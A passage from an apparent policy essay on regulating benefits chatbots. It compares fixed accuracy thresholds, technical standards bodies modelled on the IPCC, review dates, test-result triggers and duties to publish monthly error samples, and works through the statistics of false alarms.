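In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, because no past data exists to calibrate the estimate. A break-even figure partly avoids this problem, since managers need to decide only whether the probability is above 8.2%. But if informed people's estimates range from one in a thousand to one in two, the break-even figure will not settle their disagreement. The case for acting early is then strongest for measures that are cheap,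 easy to reverse or likely to produce the missing evidence.

### The cost of changing the rules

People who buy or build a system need to know what the law will require of it. The office's largest test has 3,000 questions and takes staff 250 hours, so if the ministry changed the required test every quarter and each change meant starting again, the office would spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Frequent revision also gives lobbyists more chances to weaken a rule. If the rule changed between March and June, two claimants who received the same wrong answer in those months might have different rights.

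Revising a rule only rarely also has drawbacks. If the facts change at a random moment between two reviews, the outdated rule stays in force for half the interval on average, which is six months with yearly reviews and two and a half years with five-yearly ones. Lawmakers could avoid revisions by requiring only that accuracy be "appropriate", but offices would then know even less about what to do.

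How much disruption a rule change causes depends largely on which part of the rule changes. The law could keep the same definition of a wrong answer and the same statistical method for years, while officials update an annex listing the failures to test for every January. Systems that passed the old test could keep their approval for a stated period, unless new evidence showed a serious danger. Late standards can also make a law less certain even when the evidence has not changed, as happened with the EU's high-risk requirements.

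### Five ways to design a rule

| Design | Example for a benefits chatbot | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | At most 1% of answers may be wrong | When the number states what claimants are entitled to | A number based on past models may lose its meaning |
| Standard updated by a technical body | Experts decide how offices sample and mark answers | When testing methods improve faster than laws | Agreement can be slow, and industry may influence it |
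| Review date | The duty to look up references ends after two years unless the ministry renews it | When a rule rests on a finding that may expire | The rule may be wrong between reviews |
| Trigger tied to test results | Staff take over a topic when too many answers are wrong | When tests are quick and hard to manipulate | Chance results can set it off |
| Duty to produce evidence | Each office publishes the results of its monthly sample | When little is known | It does not stop the harm it records |

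Some fixed thresholds stay appropriate as models improve. A limit of 1% wrong answers reflects a judgement about what claimants deserve, so it remains appropriate even when a better model makes it easier to meet. A threshold for the amount of computation used in training can go out of date, because the link between computation and risk can change. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want governments to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its level. Casper and colleagues defend computation thresholds for process rules such as registration, where a company included by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork. The same threshold would be much harder to defend as the basis for a ban.

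Bommasani recommends that a technical body learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate the IPCC's experts, who seek agreement through discussion rather than voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms linked to probabilities and record dissent. But the IPCC has produced only six main reports in 37 years, while the findings about language models that have gone out of date did so after 16 months on average. An AI body that worked at the IPCC's pace would do better to agree on testing methods and leave others to publish current error rates. It would also need strict rules on conflicts of interest. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding but believes it can manage the problem.

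When a rule has a review date, it matters a lot whether the rule lapses or continues if nobody acts, because the side that prefers the default can get its way by delaying the decision. A rule that protects people from serious harm should therefore probably continue by default, while one that mainly takes up staff time, like the duty to look up references, could lapse.

A trigger responds faster than a review but has to allow for chance. Suppose 100 offices each check 300 of their chatbot's answers a month, and the law makes staff take over when seven or more are wrong. If every chatbot has an error rate of exactly 1%, about three offices a month will set off the trigger by chance. Requiring a second sample of 300 to confirm the first would reduce these false alarms to about one a year across all 100 offices. But the chance of catching a chatbot with a 3% error rate in a given month would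 fall from 80% to 64%. The law could have staff take over temporarily after the first alarm and impose stricter measures only after the second.

Triggers and reviews both need current results, which duties to produce evidence can supply. Metaxa and Engler (2026) make a similar case for politics, arguing that policymakers and the public need monitoring to understand the effects of AI and have a say in them. For benefits chatbots, the law could set the 1% limit and require every office to publish its monthly results, while a technical body decided how to draw the samples and mark the answers. If the ministry had written its 2023 rule this way, the published samples would have shown invented references becoming rare. At the next review, the ministry could have told staff to check whether the sources supported the answers instead of looking up every reference.
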